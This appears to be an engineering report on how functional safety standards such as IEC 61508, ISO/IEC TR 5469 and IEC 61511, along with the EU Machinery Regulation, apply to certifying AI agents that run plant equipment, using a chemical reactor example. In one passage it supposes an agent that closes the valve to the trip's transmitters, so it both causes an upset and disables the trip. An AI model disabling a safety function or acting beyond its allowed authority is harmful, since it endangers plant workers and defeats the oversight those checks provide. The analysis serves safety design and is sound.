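# Evidence for certifying the safety of autonomous AI agents in safety-critical settings

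## What functional safety certification measures

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. For example, a device that senses rising pressure in a vessel and shuts the inlet valve before the wall gives way protects people only if it works at that moment. The vessel's thick wall also protects people, but it doesn't have to respond to anything. Engineers in chemical works, railways, power stations and factories have spent decades working out how to show in advance that such devices will work. They collect failure rates, test results and development records, and an assessor, a person or body independent of the developers, judges whether this evidence supports the claim. Anyone who wants to certify equipment that contains an AI agent starts with this scheme. An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out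 actions, through tools or machinery, without a person approving each one.

The scheme is based on IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The current edition is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's project entry (2026). Several industries have their own versions, including IEC 61511 for process plants, IEC 62061 for machinery and IEC 61513 for nuclear plants.

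### A pressure trip

A pressure trip can protect a vessel that is fed gas through a pipe. A transmitter measures the pressure, a logic solver (a small dedicated computer) compares the reading with a limit, and a valve closes on the logic solver's command. The plant's ordinary control system is separate and keeps the pressure steady from minute to minute. The trip acts only when that system has failed or cannot respond fast enough, perhaps once in several years. Each such occasion is called a demand. Closing the valve is a safety function, which is a function intended to bring equipment to a safe state, or keep it there, when a specific dangerous event threatens.

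The specification of a safety function has two parts, according to an overview of the standard (IEC, 2022). Hazard analysis determines what the function must do, and risk assessment determines how reliably it must do it. In IEC's example, a valve must open to vent a vessel within two seconds of the pressure reaching 2.6 bar, and must do so reliably enough to cut the risk by a factor of 150. This factor measures the reduction in how often accidents happen, while their severity stays the same. If an unprotected plant would kill one person about every ten years, a safety function with a risk reduction factor of 80 would lengthen the interval to about 800 years.

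### Broken parts and built-in mistakes

A failure of the trip is dangerous if it makes the trip unable, or less likely, to act on a demand. For example, the valve may stick open or, less obviously, a transmitter may freeze at a normal reading. A safe failure shuts the valve when nothing is wrong, which interrupts production but hurts nobody.

Engineers also sort failures by cause. A random hardware failure comes from wear or some other degradation of a physical part, at a time nobody can predict (Ladkin, *Systematic and random error in systems*, 2018). Large numbers of similar parts nevertheless fail at a fairly steady rate, because they degrade by the same mechanisms. Engineers can treat that rate as constant during a component's useful life, after early defects have appeared and before it wears out (Lundteigen and Rausand, *Failures and Failure Classification*). For a pressure transmitter,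 the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) uses a rate of 0.0000005 per hour for dangerous failures that automatic checks miss, or about four a year among a thousand transmitters.

The standard defines a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from a cause that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can remove. For example, if an engineer enters the trip limit as 26 bar instead of 2.6, every trip with that setting will fail on every demand between the two pressures, and a new transmitter will not help. Failures caused by software bugs, omissions from the specification and maintenance mistakes are also systematic. The standard has only two classes of failure, so any failure that is not a random hardware failure is systematic.

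The definitions that Ladkin quotes also explain why only random failures get a measured rate, because nobody can predict the events that lead to a systematic failure well enough to quantify them accurately. A count of past mistakes is a poor guide to the next product's failures, since engineers fix the mistakes they find and the next design introduces others. According to exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures*, members of the standards committee reasoned similarly. They left systematic failures out of the calculation because they thought a design change could fix such a failure permanently.

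Some practitioners think it was a mistake to leave systematic failures out of the calculation. *IEC 61511 is Wrong About Systematic Failures*, an article on the process-industry standard, points out that human reliability analysis already quantifies human error, and that a 2002 technical report from ISA, a society of automation engineers, gave methods for including systematic failures. According to the article, "difficult to quantify" came over the years to mean that no quantification was needed. Accident records give the complaint some support. IEC's overview reports a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems, which traced 44% of the primary causes to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, 6% to installation and commissioning, 15% to operation and maintenance, and 20% to later changes. Nearly two thirds of the causes were therefore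 present before the equipment entered service. The sample is small, and shares of causes are not failure rates, so these figures can't be used in the calculation. They do suggest that systematic failures, which have no measured rate, are the larger part of the problem.

### The four safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades how dependable a safety function must be using safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. Each level has a permitted range of failure frequency, and the measure used depends on how often the safety function is needed.

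When demands on a safety function come no more than once a year, as with the pressure trip, the measure is PFDavg, the average probability that the function fails dangerously on demand. It is an average because a hidden fault can go unnoticed until the next inspection, so the probability rises between inspections and drops after each one. When demands are more frequent or continuous, as for a motor drive that holds a machine below a speed limit, there may be no time to find a fault before the function is needed. The measure is then PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The bands below come from a table by the instrument maker PR electronics, and the risk reduction factors come from the 61508 Association. The last column converts the upper edge of each PFH band into years.

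| SIL | PFDavg | Risk reduction factor | PFH (per hour) | At worst, one dangerous failure in about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 | 11 years |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 114 years |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 1,140 years |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 | 11,400 years |

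The risk reduction factor is one divided by PFDavg, so IEC's factor of 150 corresponds to a PFDavg of about 0.0067, which is within SIL 2. The table stops at SIL 4 because the standard does not allow a failure target below 0.00001 per demand or 0.000000001 per hour for any single safety-related system. Its drafters judged that relatively complex systems, such as programmable ones, could not at present do better.

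A SIL applies to a whole safety function, not to its individual parts. The 61508 Association works through the example of a pressure trip with three transmitters, a duplicated logic solver and two valves. The transmitters contribute 0.000236 to the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg), the logic solver 0.0000019 and the valves 0.00105. The total is 0.00129, which gives a risk reduction of 777 and places the function in SIL 2. The logic solver's own PFDavg is about a fifth of the lower limit of the SIL 4 range, but improving it further would hardly change the result because the valves account for most of the total.

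Much of the difference between a computer and a valve lies in how well each can check itself. Diagnostic coverage is the rate of dangerous hardware failures that automatic diagnostics detect, divided by the rate of all dangerous hardware failures:

diagnostic coverage = detected dangerous failure rate ÷ (detected + undetected dangerous failure rate)

Diagnostic coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that diagnostics detect. Engineers usually grade it as low from 60%, medium from 90% and high from 99%. The Association's transmitter has dangerous failure rates of 0.0000008 detected and 0.0000005 undetected per hour, so its coverage is 8 ÷ 13, or 62%. The processor module has 99.6% coverage. The valve assembly has 16%, below the lowest grade, because it is hard to tell whether a valve that has stood open for a year will stick. Coverage can differ widely from the share of fault types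 detected. For example, diagnostics that recognise nine kinds of fault out of ten have only 50% coverage if the tenth kind causes half the dangerous failures.

### How a level applies to software

Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. For systematic failures, a higher SIL calls for more demanding development methods. The 2010 edition, for instance, highly recommends tests that execute every statement of a program from SIL 2 upward, and every branch from SIL 3 upward. Systematic capability, graded from SC 1 to SC 4, is the level of confidence that an element is free enough of systematic faults for use at the matching SIL. In an independent assessment, an assessor who took no part in the development examines all this evidence.

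The introduction to IEC's 2010 standard states that, in general, nobody can quantify the probability of systematic failures. By convention, the standard still allows the claim that a safety function achieves its numerical target if the developers have met every requirement. A SIL 3 function that relies on software can therefore be assigned a failure probability that no one has measured for the software. The standard bases the link between its methods and the number on "experience and judgement" from industry. That is a reasonable basis for conventional programs, which industry has built and used in safety equipment for decades. Agents have no comparable history, so meeting the same requirements would be much weaker evidence that an agent achieves the target.

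### What a certificate covers

The IEC leaves certification to independent bodies, and IEC 61508 does not require a certificate. *What IEC 61508 Certificates Really Mean* (2026), published by Intertek, which sells certification, states that manufacturers may claim compliance without one and warns that misreading a certificate can add risk. Much of the misreading comes from confusing certificates for a component, a complete system and an organisation's process.

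Component certificates cover parts such as transmitters and logic solvers. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) describes a market in these "compliant items", which equipment makers reuse across industries, often after an assessment by one of the TÜVs, the German inspection companies. A certificate supports using the part in a function of a given SIL. The Norwegian university page NTNU's *Certification* stresses that it does not confer that SIL on the function. A manufacturer may even have issued the certificate to itself. The 61508 Association's *The 61508 Project Engineers Hymn sheet* (2023) therefore advises buying a certified component only with the report that gives the reliability evidence and the conditions attached.

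A certificate can also cover a complete system. Intertek's *Functional Safety (FS) Certification* describes a programme for finished machines in which evaluators examine the design against its risks and validate the safety of the whole machine. Certificates can also cover how an organisation works. ABB's *Functional Safety Handbook* describes the outside certification of an automation supplier's functional safety management system, the rules and responsibilities under which its staff do safety work. A process certificate is evidence about habits and competence, not about any one product, so an AI company could earn one without anyone having measured how often its agent errs.

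### Where an AI agent strains the scheme

An AI agent in charge of the vessel's feed would read the instruments, the maintenance log and messages from operators, and adjust flow and heating through the control system. Whether the agent forms part of a safety function depends on the plant's design. Wherever its decisions affect safety, three of its features fit the scheme badly.

The agent has no complete specification. A tester can check the pressure trip against a requirement that states a pressure and a time. In machine learning, the choice of training data and of a loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors during training) replaces such requirements, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety that the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces in full. An assessor therefore cannot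 trace a given behaviour to an individual requirement. Written instructions to the agent only partly fill this gap. "Keep the unit running safely" does not specify what to do when a pump vibrates, the spare is disassembled and the night shift has asked for more output, so a test of that situation has no agreed pass mark. Specification problems were already the most common cause of the 34 incidents, all of which involved control systems far simpler to specify than an agent.

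An AI agent's behaviour can also vary on the same input. A sound trip closes the valve at 2.7 bar every time, but many AI models pick each piece of their output at random from a weighted set of possibilities, so two identical starts can lead to different actions. If an agent chooses wrongly in one run out of fifty, its errors statistically resemble the failures of a worn relay. But nothing in the agent has worn out, so the error counts as systematic under IEC 61508, a category for which the standard does not call for a failure rate. Engineers can count such errors, which they usually can't do for mistakes in a specification, but the count holds only for the situations they tried. Gofore's article lists as an open question how much statistical testing a non-deterministic algorithm needs.

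Finally, an agent can err even when none of its parts is broken. In *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, Egawa and Mariani (2022) distinguish a fault (an abnormal condition in a unit) from an error (a discrepancy between a computed value and the correct one) and a failure (the unit no longer does what its users require). In a corroded transmitter, the corrosion is the fault, the low reading it causes is the error, and the failure is that the trip does not act. An agent's processor, memory and program can all run exactly as built while the agent opens a valve that it should have left shut. One could call some flaw in its training the fault, but it can't be fixed by replacing a component or correcting a line of code.

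Hardware diagnostics detect nothing in such a case, even at 99% coverage. They are still useful for the computer that runs the agent, and IEC's 2025 draft of the third edition allows the SIL concept for hardware that runs AI software, even when the software is hard to verify. To catch wrong decisions, the designer needs a monitor, a component separate from the agent that checks its actions and can block them or trigger a safe fallback. The error detection rate is the share of the agent's dangerous decisions that the monitor catches in time. Its definition resembles that of diagnostic coverage, but the rates used to calculate diagnostic coverage come from the wear of parts, whereas the error detection rate depends on the situations the agent meets and the kinds of mistake it makes in them.

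## Deciding whether the agent is part of the safety function

Before asking for evidence about an agent, an assessor has to know how the agent can affect the safety function. If the agent decides when to bring the equipment to a safe state, its errors count against the function's safety integrity level (SIL), and the developers must show how often it errs. If the agent cannot affect the safety function, they need only show that the two stay separate. The standards are least settled for the case in between, where the agent runs a plant that a conventional device protects.

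The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 contains a scheme for making this decision. The report offers guidance rather than requirements, and it presents the scheme as an example. That status matters less outside the standards committees. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) points out that courts treat even purely informative IEC documents as a guide to how the profession thinks things should be done.

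### An agent that runs a batch reactor

Suppose a chemical plant makes its product in batches in a stirred reactor. The reactor already holds one ingredient, and a second flows in slowly and reacts with it, giving off heat. Water in a jacket around the reactor carries the heat away. If the feed runs too fast or the cooling falls short, the temperature climbs, the reaction speeds up and the pressure rises.

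An agent built on a language model runs the batches. It reads the instruments, the recipe, laboratory results and messages from the operators. It changes setpoints, the target values that the ordinary control system holds for feed rate and jacket temperature, and orders valve sequences for filling, venting and draining. The control system carries out these orders without a person approving each one.

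A conventional pressure trip with its own transmitters, logic solver and valves backs up the agent. At a fixed pressure, it shuts off the feed and opens a vent to a catch tank, regardless of the agent's commands.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 grades AI technology in two ways. The usage level, from A1 to D, describes how directly the technology affects a safety function. The technology class, from I to III, describes how far known methods can show that the technology is safe enough. Developers can build and review class I technology entirely under existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards cover only part of what is needed, but developers can identify further requirements and methods to cover the rest. For class III, no known set of properties and methods would reduce the risk enough.

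| Usage level | Role of the AI technology | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | Existing standards apply | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No known methods |
| A2 | Works in the safety-related system but cannot make its decisions automatically, for example a diagnostic | Existing standards apply | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No known methods |
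| B1 | Helps only to develop the system; the resulting function can make automatic decisions | Existing standards apply | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No known methods |
| B2 | Helps only to develop the system; the resulting function cannot make automatic decisions | Existing standards apply | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No known methods |
| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Existing standards apply | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No known methods |
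| D | Lies outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | Existing standards apply | Existing standards apply | Existing standards apply |

Developers derive the additional requirements for class II at each usage level from existing concepts of risk reduction and from the research that TR 5469 surveys, rather than taking them from a finished list. For class III, the table does not distinguish between a component that is central to a safety function and one that influences it indirectly. Level D is the only level at which the class does not matter.

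A footnote restricts levels A1 to C to AI that learns during development and then stays fixed. At level D, the AI may keep learning in operation. The developers of the reactor's agent could freeze its model but let it write notes after each batch and read them before the next, so its behaviour would change without retraining. The footnote does not mention this, so the assessor would have to decide whether the notes count as learning in operation. A cautious developer would freeze the notes too, or have someone review each change to them.

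### Three placements in the reactor

A designer might put the agent inside the trip so that it could recognise a runaway reaction from the temperature trend and a late laboratory result before the pressure reached the fixed limit. The agent would then be part of the safety-related system and act automatically, which is level A1. If it only compared the trip's transmitters with other instruments and reported any suspect transmitter, the level would be A2. The level of such a diagnostic can change with its role, because one safety function may depend on it entirely while another has many more checks. In either role, a class III agent has no accepted route to approval.

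An agent that controls setpoints and valves but has no part in the trip is at level C. TR 5469's example of this level is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. Suppose the trip has a risk reduction factor of 777, as in the 61508 Association's worked example, and the pressure reaches the trip limit once in ten years under conventional control. The trip would then fail to meet a demand about once in 7,800 years. If the agent's mistakes raise the demand rate to one a year, that interval falls to about 780 years, although the trip itself has not changed. Above one demand a year, the designers would also have to measure the trip's dependability by PFH instead of PFDavg.

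This calculation assumes that the agent cannot weaken the trip. An agent with authority over valves might, while preparing for maintenance, close the valve between the vessel and the trip's transmitters. If the agent then caused an upset, the trip would still read a normal pressure, so the agent would have both created the demand on the trip and disabled it. To claim level C, the designer has to prevent the agent from operating such valves.

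On a strict reading, the class III entry at level C leaves no accepted way to use a class III agent as a controller, even behind a very dependable trip. But the scope of TR 5469 includes using non-AI safety functions to protect AI-controlled equipment, which is the arrangement in the reactor. The designers can reconcile the two by not relying on the agent to behave well. They would assume that it causes demands on the trip as often as conventional limits on its commands allow, and design the trip for that frequency. If those limits still allow one demand per batch, a plant that runs three batches a week would have to assume 156 demands a year. Tighter limits on feed rate and temperature would reduce that number, and engineers can check those limits by ordinary methods.

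A note in TR 5469 gives this approach some support, because it assigns level C to AI techniques that clearly provide additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. But the table has no separate entry for a class III controller behind an adequate trip, and an assessor could reject the argument.

Ladkin has a more basic objection to TR 5469's treatment of controllers. TR 5469 describes AI as a model that holds knowledge and a conventional algorithm that queries the model, for example to make a prediction. Ladkin contrasts this with adaptive flight control, in which a neural network adjusts the commands to an aircraft's control surfaces or engines. The network's output is a command, and a wrong command can cause harm directly. NASA flew an MD-11 airliner this way, using engine thrust alone, after a 1989 accident in which a DC-10 lost all its aerodynamic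 controls. Ladkin concludes that electrotechnical standards have not dealt adequately with the safety of such controllers, and that TR 5469 does not remedy this.

Ladkin excludes language models from the argument, but much of the objection still applies to the reactor's agent because it also issues commands. The definition of level C still fits the agent well enough, but the objection casts doubt on how much the rest of TR 5469 would help a developer who had to show that the agent's commands were safe.

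Level D requires much more separation. For example, the agent could write batch reports from a one-way copy of the plant's data, without being able to send anything back to the control system. TR 5469 also mentions separation within one computer, by a sandbox (a restricted environment for a program) or a hypervisor (software that separates systems running on one machine). The developers would then need evidence about the barrier but would not have to assess the language model. An agent cut off only from the trip would remain at level C if it could still change the feed rate, because that affects how often the trip has to act.

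### Is a language model class II or class III?

The agent's class determines whether it has any route to approval above level D. TR 5469 says only that deep learning models are "more likely" to be class II or III. It grades each technology element separately. The program libraries that carry out a neural network's arithmetic can be class I, because engineers can review them like other software. The dispute is over the class of the trained model that runs on them.

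The case for class II starts from the fact that a trained model's errors can be counted. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) treat machine learning as a kind of statistical fitting. Braband works for the rail manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the inspection company TÜV Rheinland. They propose counting the AI's errors toward the permitted rate of dangerous random failures. For example, a SIL 1 function in continuous use may fail dangerously up to 0.00001 times per hour. If the hardware accounts for 0.000002, the AI could make up to 0.000008 dangerous errors per hour, or one in about 14 years. This departs from the usual treatment of software errors as systematic failures without a rate, but it gives developers a specific error rate to demonstrate.

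A narrow task would strengthen the case. Suppose the agent may only choose among twelve approved valve sequences and move two setpoints within fixed ranges. The developers could then list the dangerous choices, run the agent many times on a simulated reactor and count how often it made one. They could also add the supervision and fallback measures that TR 5469 describes.

The case for class III rests on the conditions that such an estimate must meet, many of which Braband and Schäbe set out. The assessor needs access to the model to check it. The training data must represent the situations the system will meet, and the developers need a way to detect inputs that lie outside them. They also need a measure of fit that weights errors by their importance, because a good average score is not enough. Braband and Schäbe illustrate this with four small data sets that agree on all the relevant statistics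 to at least two decimal places, although a straight line properly describes only one of them. Their worked example of an assessment is a classifier with one numerical input and two categories.

A general-purpose language model is very different from that example. Its developers did not choose its training text to represent the operation of this reactor, and the plant's owner may have no access to the text or the model's internals. Although the agent can choose from only twelve permitted sequences, it reads free text from operators, so nobody can list all the inputs that could affect its choice. The simulated runs would give an error rate only for the messages and upsets that the testers thought of.

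There is a stronger case today for putting a general-purpose model in class III than in class II. Narrowing the agent's task still helps, because conventional software can reject any command outside the task's limits, and developers can certify that software by existing methods. The agent could still issue a permitted command at the wrong time. A developer could argue that the agent is class II for one such task, but extending the argument to another plant would take fresh work, because the effectiveness of the additional methods differs between applications and usage levels. The class depends on whether known methods can demonstrate that the agent's mistakes are rare enough, so a more capable model would not move to class II merely by making fewer of them.

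### AI in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508

TR 5469 is guidance, while a claim of compliance refers to IEC 61508 itself. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI in its table of software architecture techniques as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". According to *AI at work* (2021), the technique is neither recommended nor advised against at SIL 1. It is "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4.

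*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) summarises the reasons given in a companion table. AI may make it harder to meet the specification, avoid design faults, keep the system simple, predict its behaviour and design it so that engineers can test it.

Engineers disagree about how strict the row is. Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university course text, concludes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. But Lundteigen also explains that a designer who uses a technique graded "not recommended" should justify the choice. By that explanation, the row strongly discourages AI, but a developer with good enough evidence could in principle justify using it.

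Braband and Schäbe read the row more narrowly still. They quote the standard's description of the technique, in which AI forecasts and corrects faults and supports maintenance and supervision. The AI uses rules that developers can derive from the specification and check against it. On this reading, the row would discourage a trip that uses AI to reconfigure itself after a transmitter fails, because the trip's behaviour would become unpredictable. The row would not cover an AI model that performs the system's normal function.

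The wording supports Braband and Schäbe's reading, and the description fits a program of explicit rules much better than a language model. But their reading helps a developer little in practice, because the reasons in the companion table apply just as well to an AI model that decides when to close the valve, and they accept that the system must be predictable, at least statistically. In 2024 the row in TR 5469 was under review for future editions, according to its drafters.

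### The third edition and ISO/IEC TS 22440

The third edition of IEC 61508 adds the technology classes. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1, which contains the general requirements, applied to class I software. It also applied to class II software in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification then in preparation. It did not apply to class III software.

IEC's draft of Part 3, on software, was less clear than that of Part 1. Its scope clause stated that the document applied to class I, then listed classes II and III after a semicolon, without a verb. This could mean that Part 3 covers all three classes, or the drafters may have lost a qualification in editing. Part 3 mentioned TS 22440 only in a note, as a source of further details, whereas Part 1 made it a condition for class II. The two drafts also cited different clause numbers for the class definitions.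 A developer who relied on Part 3 alone might believe that the standard covered class III agents, contrary to Part 1.

Voting on the final drafts closed in November 2026, but IEC's project entry still listed Part 1 as in development after that and showed no approval or publication. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

The summary of the final draft of Part 1 mentions a "clarification" of the scope on AI using technology classes, but does not state which classes are included. It adds that the requirements related to AI, human factors and security are limited to hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance. The change list in IEC's entry for Part 3 does not mention the classes. Until IEC publishes the text, the 2025 wording is the best indication of the scope, but it is not a sound basis for a certification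 plan. The new edition is unlikely to contain a detailed method for AI, and much therefore depends on TS 22440.

TS 22440 has three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples of application. The first part covers AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI as a development tool. Developers are to use it with the applicable functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN. Under a proposal published by the British standards body BSI, the series covers all types of AI technology unless a passage specifies otherwise, with particular detail on machine learning.

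| Part of TS 22440 | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|
| 1, Requirements | Registered as a new project on 6 May 2024; DIN lists it as a project begun in February 2025 |
| 2, Guidance | Registered as a new project on 6 May 2024 |
| 3, Examples of application | Committee draft; voting and comment period closed in April 2026 |

The dates for the first two parts come from the catalogue entries for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* Parts 1 and 2. They record when work began, and the committees may have made progress since. The entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* Part 3 is more recent. A committee draft is an early text on which national bodies comment, so at least the examples were some way from publication in the spring of 2026. If IEC publishes the third edition with the 2025 wording before TS 22440 is ready, developers will not yet be able to look up the conditions under which the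 standard admits class II software. The 2025 text of Part 1 gives no conditions for class III.

### Advice from nine agencies, and the operator's part

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia, and seven other agencies issued joint guidance to plant owners on AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical equipment. The guidance covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. The agencies warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently in industrial settings, and that it can produce plausible but false information. They conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

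The agencies advise against putting the agent inside the trip. For an agent that runs the reactor from outside the trip, they advise owners to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also recommend a way to fall back to conventional automation or manual control. They describe language models as typically used mainly in business systems, possibly on data exported from the plant, so an agent that changes setpoints goes well beyond the use they expect. The guidance does not bind an assessor, and the agencies give no failure rates or tests to support the warning. Even so, a developer who proposed a language model for a safety decision would have to justify rejecting the advice of nine agencies.

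A plant could respond by making the agent an adviser that recommends a new feed rate for an operator to accept or reject. Under the definition used here, the software would no longer be an agent, since a person would approve each action, but it could still affect what happens in the reactor. If the pressure starts to rise and the software attributes the reading to a faulty transmitter, an operator who believes the explanation may leave the feed running. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that people who rely on AI can miss safety information that the AI has missed, and can lose the skill to run equipment manually. False alarms add to the operators' workload and can lead to further mistakes.

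The usual reply is that the operator provides an independent check, but the value of that check depends on whether the operator has other information and enough time to use it. An operator who sees the plant only through the software's summary has nothing to compare it with. The agencies recommend keeping people involved in important decisions, and they suggest training staff to compare the AI's output with other sensors or with their own senses.

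The grading should therefore depend on the decision that the advice informs. Advice that affects feed rates can change how often the trip has to act, so level C is the natural grading. Some plants count an operator's response to an alarm as part of their risk reduction. Advice on that response comes close to level A2, because it is used in the safety function but doesn't make the decision automatically. A summary that engineers read after the batch has ended may qualify for level D, provided nobody uses it to change the settings for the next batch.

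IEC 61508 gives little guidance on the human side of this judgement. A person can be part of a safety-related system, according to a note in IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1, but the document does not consider the related human factors requirements in detail. The plant would need its own evidence of how often operators catch bad advice, for instance from simulator exercises in which the software is set up to give wrong advice.

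## What the standards for factories, process plants and nuclear sites allow

IEC 61508 and TR 5469 apply across industries. A machine builder, a chemical company or a nuclear operator also has to satisfy the standards of its own industry and, in the European Union, laws on machinery and AI. These documents generally allow an agent to work alongside conventional safety functions, but they give developers much less scope to have the agent perform a safety function itself.

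### Machines and robots

Two standards cover the safety functions of machine controls, such as stopping a press when a hand breaks a light beam. ISO 13849, from committee TC 199 of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), grades these functions in performance levels from a to e. Level d has the same PFH band as SIL 2, and level e the same as SIL 3. IEC 62061, from the IEC's committee TC 44, uses SILs 1 to 3.

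Neither standard gives a method for certifying a trained model. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) states that manufacturers could hardly show compliance for a safety function that used AI, because the European machinery standards were written with only conventionally programmed software in mind. The 2021 ISO technical report TR 22100-5 helps designers include machine learning in a machine's risk assessment, provided the machine acts within set limits, but it excludes AI in safety-related sensors and controls.

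Manufacturers want AI in those places because it could make robots more productive. A robot arm that always moves slowly is safe to work beside but gets little done, whereas one that recognises people could slow down only when someone is near. A mobile robot could steer around a person instead of stopping. Adler and Klaes point out that such functions depend on many assumptions about their surroundings. If the engineers did not consider cyclists in an open yard, the robot may carry out its manoeuvre exactly as specified and still hit one.

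Adler and Klaes give two reasons why it is hard to add AI methods to the tables that prescribe software methods for each SIL. First, the standards do not state how effective the existing software methods are, so nobody can check whether a new method for AI is equally good. Second, trained classifiers made errors on between one in ten and one in a thousand inputs, while SIL 4 allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Better models would not solve the first problem. The second reason is weaker, because the error rates date from 2022, IEC 62061 stops at SIL 3, and a camera system that misjudges one image may correct itself on the next.

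ISO 10218, from ISO's robotics committee TC 299, covers industrial robots and the installations around them. Its 2025 edition sets out robots' safety functions in more detail than the previous edition, but it has no method for a trained model that performs such a function.

An agent can still plan the movements of an arm that loads a press. Conventional safety functions would limit the arm's speed and reach and stop it when someone opens the gate. The developer could then claim that the installation meets ISO 10218, because these functions work whatever movement the agent orders. The claim would not cover hazards that these functions don't control. For example, the agent might keep the arm within its speed and reach limits but put a hot part on a conveyor that carries it to a packer's hands.

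### The Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, manufacturers who sell machines in the EU must follow the Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*), which replaces a directive from 2006. Some older guides give the original date of 14 January, which was later corrected, according to a table by IBF Solutions, a firm that sells compliance software. The law firm Gowling WLG notes in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) that there is no transition period.

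Manufacturers of most machines can assess their own products, but the regulation requires a third party to assess six categories, according to a summary by the European Parliament. The third party is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. Another is machinery with such systems built in. Manufacturers of self-evolving safety components need outside assessment even if they fully apply harmonised standards, which are European standards that give products a presumption of compliance with the law. Manufacturers of some other hazardous machines can avoid outside assessment by fully applying those standards.

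The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could be read narrowly, to cover only systems that keep learning after delivery. Intertek (2025) prefers a broader reading that also covers models trained during development and then fixed, because their behaviour still came from learning. Intertek has a commercial interest in the broader reading, but Gowling WLG also expects any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions to need a notified body.

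The regulation's rules on risk assessment refer to an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour after sale, which gives some support to the narrow reading. But the regulation also lets the Commission make assessment compulsory for a category when existing methods of risk assessment are uncertain. This gives some support to the broader reading, because that concern applies to frozen models too.

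The European Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to the regulation. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an expert group approved the first four chapters on 5 November 2026, but the editors had not yet agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions. Until they do, a developer should plan for a notified body even if the model is frozen. An assessment may turn out to be an unnecessary use of time and money, but if one is required, the product cannot lawfully go on sale without it. An agent that writes notes and later acts on them would be hard to call fixed under either reading.

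The European Union's regulation also sets requirements for the control system of a self-evolving machine:

- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for one year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

Other rules apply to every machine. For example, errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to them. Manufacturers can show that an agent stays within a movement space by limiting the machine with conventional controls, but they have no comparable way to show that none of the agent's errors within that space is hazardous. The regulation allows for objectives that the state of the art does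 not permit a manufacturer to meet fully, but the design must then come as close to them as possible. A notified body would still have to judge whether the design comes close enough, without a harmonised standard for AI to refer to.

### Process plants

IEC 61511 governs safety functions such as the pressure trip. It separates the basic process control system, which runs the plant, from the safety instrumented system, which brings the plant to a safe state. The two systems may exchange data, but a failure of the control system must not compromise the safety functions.

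IEC 61511 has no separate route for learned behaviour. It refers developers of safety devices programmed in general-purpose languages to IEC 61508, so an agent inside the trip would face the obstacles described in the previous section. The requirements for an agent in the control system are much weaker, because ordinary control does not need a SIL. The standard limits how much risk reduction the plant can claim for such a controller, but allows its use. The developer can therefore say that the agent works in a plant whose safety functions comply with IEC 61511. That claim covers the safety functions and their separation from the control system, and does not give the agent a rating.

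### A learned controller on a distillation column

A chemical plant at Yokkaichi in Japan has used this arrangement since 2022. JSR owned the plant at the time of the first test, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. The plant makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, and purifies it in a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points.

Conventional controllers ran much of the process but could not manage one column well. Operators there adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that the control-equipment maker Yokogawa sponsored. They had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could upset the balance by suddenly changing the air temperature.

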